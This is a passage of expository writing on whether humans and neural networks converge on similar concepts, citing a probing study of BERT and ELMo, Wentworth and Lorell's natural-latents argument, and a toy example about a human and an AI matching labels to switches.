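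Everitt's warning applies to names that researchers choose after looking at a factor. Testing whether a network separates a human category before anyone supplies the label is more informative. *Asking without Telling* (2020) tested two early language models, BERT and ELMo, by training a classifier that had to sort cases into subclasses of its own before answering yes or no. Some subclasses matched human categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, had no counterpart in the standard labels. So some human categories appear without labels, but the researchers still needed human labels to recognise which subclass was for people.

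Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. They take this, along with the human concepts that researchers have found in neural networks, as evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. The evidence from networks is weakened by the fact that today's networks learn largely from text and pictures that people made. In a forum reply, one of the two wrote that anyone trying to apply their results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". Even if two agents have the same natural latents, they still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

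How much a few labels help depends on what else the agents share. Suppose B is a human whose two bits are the positions of two switches behind a panel, and an AI can see the switches too. The AI knows how she explains the lamp, but not which switch she calls the first or whether "1" means up or down, so there are four possibilities. If she tells the AI the value of her first bit on a day when the lamp is on, two remain. If she also does this on a day when the lamp is off, only one remains. But if the bits affect nothing except the lamp, the AI has nothing behind the panel to compare her labels with, and she has no way of knowing what her first bit is either.
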